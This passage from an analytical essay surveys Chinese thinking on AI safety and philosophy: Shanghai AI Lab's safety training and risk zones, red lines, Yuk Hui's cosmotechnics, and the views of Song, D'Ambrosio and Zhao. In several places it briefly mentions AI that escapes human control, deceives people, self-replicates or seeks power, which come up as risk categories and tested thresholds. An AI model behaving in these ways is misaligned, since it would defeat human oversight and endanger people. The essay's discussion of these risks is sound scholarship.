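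Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to apply the rule. The laboratory trained an existing model further, using automated checkers to reward safe, ethical and accurate answers. The model's scores rose by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. Plotting the first figure against the second gives a line at about 74 degrees, but different tests would give a different angle. The experiment better supports the simpler point that developers can sometimes make a model safer without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the same training would control a much more powerful system.

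Yang and colleagues add limits to the 45-degree rule, with "red lines" for irreversible, catastrophic outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Their red lines, which they take from an international group of scientists, concern AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) turns these lines into green, yellow and red zones. If a model is in the red zone, developers must suspend its development or deployment until they have reduced the risk. The laboratory tested 18 models in areas such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication and found none in the red zone, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The tests covered only models available by July 10, 2025, so they provide little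 evidence about the systems in use now.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The imagery of balance works least well for irreversible mistakes, where limits matter most. An oversalted stew or a hot summer does limited damage before something corrects it. A short-term deviation from the 45-degree line might also be harmless, but if a system meanwhile escapes human control or helps someone release a deadly virus, returning to the line won't repair the damage.

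Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their metaphor. They want AI safety to develop like an immune system, which grows stronger through contact with disease. But they point out biological systems can survive individual failures, while advanced AI "cannot afford irreversible catastrophic errors". They therefore propose halting a system that crosses a red line, redefining its safety margin and rebuilding it from a verified checkpoint. This would work for dangers that engineers detect in time.

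An excess may also reinforce itself rather than reverse. The preface to Framework 3.0 warns that AI has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way and that its progress might outpace human foresight and control. If that happens, each gain in capability would speed up the next.

Yellow lines fit the traditional habit of looking for a change before it is obvious, but an early warning only helps if someone has already decided how to respond. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that Zeng co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, recommends such preparation where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would test for dangerous abilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, and people would keep the option to take over, roll back or shut down a system. The report found that fewer than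 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, or for controlling how companies deploy AI.

### Harmony and dissent

Critics have a political reason to distrust the language of harmony, since a government that calls for harmony may be asking them to be quiet. After President Hu Jintao began to promote a "harmonious society" in 2004, Chinese internet users mocked the slogan by saying that posts deleted by censors had been "harmonized".

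Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, partly support this reading of the 2019 national principles, though their account is more sympathetic. They describe harmony as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict. They say Confucian societies don't tolerate disinformation because it promotes discord. They also say the Chinese state keeps full access to personal data while restricting what companies may do with it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts the 2021 norms with China's use of facial recognition to track Uighurs.

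Defenders can answer that this misuses the idea, since classical harmony requires difference. Zeng's slides include the advice "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" But they also describe the Japanese version of harmony, *wa*, as involving "peaceful unity and conformity", so the word can have both meanings even within one presentation. Citizens can use the standard in the classical texts to criticize the slogan, but the texts cannot show that a government meets that standard.

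Another criticism is that the principles are too vague to constrain anyone. Fung and Etienne say they are "not paths to regulation", and CSET notes that the 2021 norms don't specify enforcement or penalties. Framework 3.0 isn't binding either, although Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick.

China also has binding rules. Yao lists laws on personal information and data security, along with measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reports that the amendment adds an article on AI, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. Jin's *促进人工智能健康发展* (2026) quotes the article and a law professor who says it reflects the policy of coordinating development and security. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring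 and supervision, but it sets no threshold at which a company must stop. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports plans to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, so more rules may follow.

These rules show that Chinese AI policy is more than vague principles, but they don't resolve the criticism about dissent. Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content had been the "core driver" of China's binding AI regulations. The stricter rules therefore serve partly to enforce the kind of harmony that critics object to.

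Chinese statements defend differences between countries more strongly than differences within them. The 2019 national principles call for full respect for each country's approach to AI governance, and Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations. Shi Bo's advice to kings, by contrast, was about disagreement at home. The closest equivalent in the four texts is an article in the 2021 norms that encourages users to report security flaws and gaps in policy or law, but doesn't mention a right to object to the government's uses of AI.

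## Yuk Hui's cosmotechnics and whether there is a Chinese view of technology

Chinese officials want each country to be free to govern AI in its own way, but in their statements they assume that everyone will be governing much the same technology. The philosopher Yuk Hui, who trained as a computer engineer, questions that assumption. He thinks different cultures could develop different kinds of technology, and he uses China as his test case.

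### Heidegger and two claims about technology

Hui's book *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) responds to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In a 1953 lecture, Heidegger argued that the essence of modern technology is a way of relating to the world, rather than any machine. People come to treat everything as "standing-reserve", or stock that they can measure and exploit. They see a forest as timber and a river as a supply of power. Heidegger contrasted this with the ancient Greek idea of *techne*, in which making something meant bringing it forth.

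In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), Hui calls this critique more significant than ever. But he objects that Heidegger left no room for any technology besides the Greek and the modern. To make room for others, Hui sets out two opposed claims:

- **Technology is universal.** Tools everywhere extend the body and store memory outside it. Cultures have different tools because their circumstances differ.
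- **Technology is not universal.** A culture's cosmology, or its account of how the universe is ordered, enables and constrains its technology. There are therefore many technologies rather than one.

The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan held a version of the first claim. He thought the wheel came from a general human tendency, while local conditions determined whether a particular wheel had spokes. Hui thinks this explains a good deal but leaves out cosmology.

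Both claims can be true if they are about different things. Hui accepts that toolmaking is older than modern humans, but denies that every culture has understood it in the same way. He can therefore argue that "technics", as certain European philosophers define it, never existed in China, while also noting that 16th-century Europeans admired China's advanced technology.

That is the weaker form of Hui's argument. In the stronger form, cosmology also affects what people build and how it works. His claim that different traditions can produce different technological futures depends on the stronger form, which is much harder to prove.

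Hui calls the link between technology and cosmology "cosmotechnics", which he defines as the unification of the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Tim Ingold. The Cree people of northeastern Canada say that reindeer are easy to kill because the animals offer themselves to the hunter out of goodwill. For the Cree, hunting is both a technique and a moral relationship, which depends on what they think an animal is. In Hui's account, the modern West also has a cosmotechnics, which separates nature from culture and treats nature as a resource.

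Myths about the origin of technology differ in a similar way. In the Greek story, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and suffers for it. In the Chinese one, the ancient ruler Shennong invents farming and medicine, and risks poisoning himself by tasting hundreds of plants to learn which are edible. He does not rebel against heaven, and people owe their skills to his kindness as a sage. Hui therefore objects when writers treat Prometheus as a symbol of all humanity.

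### Dao and qi

Hui describes Chinese cosmotechnics through the relationship between *dao*, the way, and *qi*, a vessel or tool. This *qi* is a different word from the more familiar *qi* that means breath or energy. A commentary in the *Book of Changes* places dao "above forms" and qi "below forms". Dao and qi belong together in Confucian ritual, where people maintain morality partly by using the right vessels in the right way.

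Hui's fullest illustration is a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, about a butcher called Pao Ding. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, and a good one cuts through tendon and needs one every year. Pao Ding finds the gaps between the bones and tendons, so his knife is still sharp after 19 years. He says he cares about dao, which goes beyond skill. A duke who hears this replies that he now knows how to live.

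The story supports the weaker form of Hui's argument better than the stronger one, because Pao Ding's knife is ordinary. A bad butcher could ruin the same knife in a month, so the difference is in the person's relationship to the tool. Traditional Chinese medicine is a better example of the stronger form. Its practitioners understand the body in terms of yin and yang, which leads them to different diagnoses and treatments. We cannot tell from the cosmology whether those treatments work.

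In Hui's history, the relationship between dao and qi changed repeatedly and then broke down. After Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars of the mid-19th century, Chinese reformers tried to import Western technology only as a tool while keeping Chinese thought intact. Hui thinks they failed because technology changes the way people think and live. If he is right, adding a layer of Chinese values to AI systems without changing anything else about them may fail too.

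### More than one future for AI

Hui objects to the idea that all technology is heading for the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human understanding and control. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview with the editor Nathan Gardels during the coronavirus pandemic, he said he opposed "the complete realization of a unified global system" and wanted technology to develop in different directions instead. In *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he connected this "technodiversity" to different ways of thinking. He cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that researchers had not agreed on what intelligence is, and that AI offers just one model of it.

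Hui asks why people are building today's AI and whether they could build something else, whereas people who advise harmony between humans and AI usually take the machine as given and ask how people should treat it or how it should treat them. Even if everyone on Earth got along well with the same few chatbots, Hui would see a technological monoculture.

Hui doesn't exempt China from this criticism. When Gardels pointed out that Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to mean gene-edited babies and a surveillance state, Hui replied that better algorithms for China's social credit system would only add to the existing monoculture. In the 2017 essay, he also rejects a world order in which China or Russia simply replaces the United States as the leading power.

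Hui does not want to return to tradition either. He thinks traditional Chinese metaphysics is an essential starting point but not enough to deal with modern technology. In Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking*, he noted that applying Confucian moral philosophy to sex robots might sound ridiculous, partly because the tradition never treated technology as a separate subject. He was unimpressed by the revival of traditional landscape painting and the associated mountain retreats, which he said were often available only to "the ultra-rich or burnt-out nihilists". He wants people to use the mismatch between old ideas and new machines to rethink both.

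Hui also has a political reason for caution. Before the Second World War, philosophers of Japan's Kyoto School hoped to overcome Western modernity by drawing on Eastern thought, and some came to support total war as a way to do so. Hui calls this "metaphysical fascism" and says it must be avoided under all circumstances.

### What would anyone build?

Critics want to know what a different technology would look like. Norton (2022), in *Technology After Hegemony*, reviewed Hui's later book *Art and Cosmotechnics* and found few concrete examples in it. Norton instead took one from Hui's first book, which describes a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets web standards. A European programmer proposed organizing all objects like a family tree. Chinese and Japanese participants pointed out that where the European model has one word for a relative, their languages have several,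 depending on whether the relative is on the mother's or the father's side.

This example is useful because it shows how an apparently neutral standard can contain one culture's categories, and because engineers could act on it. But it concerns vocabulary, and a programmer could fix the problem without holding any view about heaven and earth.

Hui's best reply is that philosophy changes people's aims before it changes their tools. He cites the Enlightenment, which altered the basic principles of politics, law and education. A critic can also show that a technology is developing in the wrong direction without having built an alternative. These points defend Hui's criticism, but supporting the claim that AI could develop along a different path still requires at least one system that works differently because of the ideas behind it.

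Competition is another difficulty. If a country chose a slower or more modest form of AI to suit its own traditions, rivals with more powerful systems might force it to change course, much as defeat in the Opium Wars pushed China to modernize. Hui recognizes this pressure and calls for a new global politics, but he says his essay doesn't amount to a program. Technological diversity would probably require agreements that keep countries from losing out when they hold back.

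Norton also objects that Hui's contrast between civilizations is reductive. *Art and Cosmotechnics* presents Western thought as tragic and built on conflict, and Chinese thought as keeping opposites in continuity and harmony. Norton especially objects to Hui treating the United States and Europe as one unit in art and philosophy, and thinks Hui's phrasing sometimes reverts to fixed cultural identities.

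Hui answers that such critics misread him. He says he starts from a particular place to find out what new thinking can come from it, not to describe how all Chinese people think. He also told Gardels that generalizations on this scale have exceptions. Hui himself cites an important one, the anthropologist Philippe Descola's finding that Renaissance Europe had a different cosmology from modern Europe. That weakens the contrast between East and West, but it helps Hui's broader case because it means a society's view of nature can change.

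### Philosophy or memory?

If cosmology shapes technology, it might also shape how people feel about AI. Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute's China Center, argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that there has been less panic about AI in China than in the West partly because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans above the rest of nature. People who already believe they share the universe with other beings, some more capable than humans, may find it easier to accept AI as another. Song also credits the *Book of Changes*, which treats change as the normal state of things, and the three traditions' emphasis on self-cultivation, which directs attention first to human failings.

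Song's own evidence complicates the argument. Song says that human-centered thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China, so the old philosophy can't simply be the public's outlook. Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers worry about human autonomy, and that Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, especially about machines in family life and the care of the elderly. Many of the calmer philosophers doubted that machines would surpass human intelligence, which was easier to doubt when Song wrote in 2020 than it is now.

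The premise that humans are only one part of nature can also support opposite conclusions about AI. One is that AI might be another companion. But Song points out that AI did not develop naturally, so respect for nature may require people to guide it and sometimes suppress it.

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who wants humans to keep ultimate control of AI, explains the difference through history. In the July 2026 interview that Pekingnology published, Xue said that Europe and the United States went through the earlier industrial revolutions and the painful adjustments remain in their collective memory, while the technologies were already mature when they reached China. The interviewer suggested that China's memory is instead one of falling behind, and Xue agreed that this concern exists.

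Hui also explains Asian enthusiasm for technology historically, but his history is almost the reverse. He told Kunstkritikk that Europe modernized fairly gradually, and China and Japan much faster. In the 2016 book, he describes modernization in the East as a total break with the past. If the West's painful change made people wary and Asia's more violent change made them keen, the amount of pain can't be the whole explanation. National humiliation may matter more, because it gives people a reason to want technology even when it disrupts their lives.

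*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024) reports two surveys about people's ideal AI, while neither Song nor Xue offers survey data. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it than European Americans did. This fits Song's account and contrasts with the emphasis on control in Chinese official statements. However, African American respondents resembled both of the other groups in some ways, so people can want a closer connection with AI without having inherited Confucianism or Daoism. Ge and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

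Comparing more countries could help separate the two explanations. If philosophy is the main cause, attitudes in Japan and South Korea should resemble China's, since those countries share much of its philosophical heritage. If late industrialization is the main cause, people in countries that industrialized late without that heritage should be just as positive. Recent economic growth could also make people optimistic, so researchers would need to account for it separately.

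### Daoist doubts about prediction

Chinese philosophy can also make people more critical of AI. *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) contrasts the hope that AI will let people predict and control the world with the *Laozi* and *Zhuangzi*, which encourage readers to accept how little they can know or control. A prediction can also help bring about what it predicts. If police patrol a neighborhood because software predicts crime there, they will tend to find more of it, and their records will make the neighborhood look even more dangerous.

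D'Ambrosio has similar doubts about making AI ethical by giving it precise goals. The economist Joshua Gans once rewarded his daughter with candy whenever she helped her younger brother use the bathroom, so she made him drink more water to earn more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed AI that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behavior. D'Ambrosio suggests that such a system might *remain* uncertain. This is a more specific design idea than most appeals to Daoism offer.

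The argument is less convincing when D'Ambrosio says that AI leaves little room for ambiguity because it is mathematical. A model can give one reading of a sentence a 60% chance and another 40%, and Russell's proposal relies on mathematics of this kind. Mathematics can therefore express doubt, though it may miss something about human doubt.

D’Ambrosio doesn't claim to be giving the Daoist position, and says the classics have "absolutely nothing to say about AI", but they can still offer a useful way to think about it. In one story from the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener who carries water by hand refuses a labor-saving device because he fears it would make his heart mechanical too. D’Ambrosio takes this as a warning against calculating everything rather than a rejection of technology. The philosopher Liu Yongmou has a similar worry. Bertrand (2026), in *What’s left for us after AI?*, quotes him as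 saying that humanity's biggest problem is "the machinization of humans, not the humanization of machines".

### Zhao Tingyang's warning against human values

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more worried about machines becoming like humans. Zhao (2019) argued that the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness rather than capability, and that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because these are the basis of all hostility. He returned to the subject in a June 2025 talk at Tsinghua. In a translated extract posted by the social media user nfultz (2026), Zhao calls human nature selfish, greedy and cruel, and warns that aligning AI with it "contains a risk of human species suicide".

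AI researchers can reply that alignment doesn't mean copying human motives. A doctor can understand a patient's craving for a drug without sharing it, and an AI could learn what people want without wanting it for itself. Zhao's warning applies more strongly to systems that learn by imitating people, since their training material includes plenty of greed and cruelty.

But removing human desires wouldn't make AI safe. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding summarizes another essay in which Zhao treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence and sets conditions for safety. One is practically unlimited energy, so that humans and superintelligence don't have to compete for it. Another is a mechanism that destroys an AI if it tries to change its own program. The energy condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that all hostility comes from human desires and values, because two parties can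 fight over a scarce resource without either being greedy or cruel.

Zhao's position also conflicts with Yi Zeng's plan for human-AI symbiosis, which would give AI a sense of self and then empathy. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has a similar aim to Zeng's and wants "to set a heart for machines", according to Bertrand. The three therefore do not share a single Chinese approach to AI, because they hold opposing views on whether to make it more like a human being.
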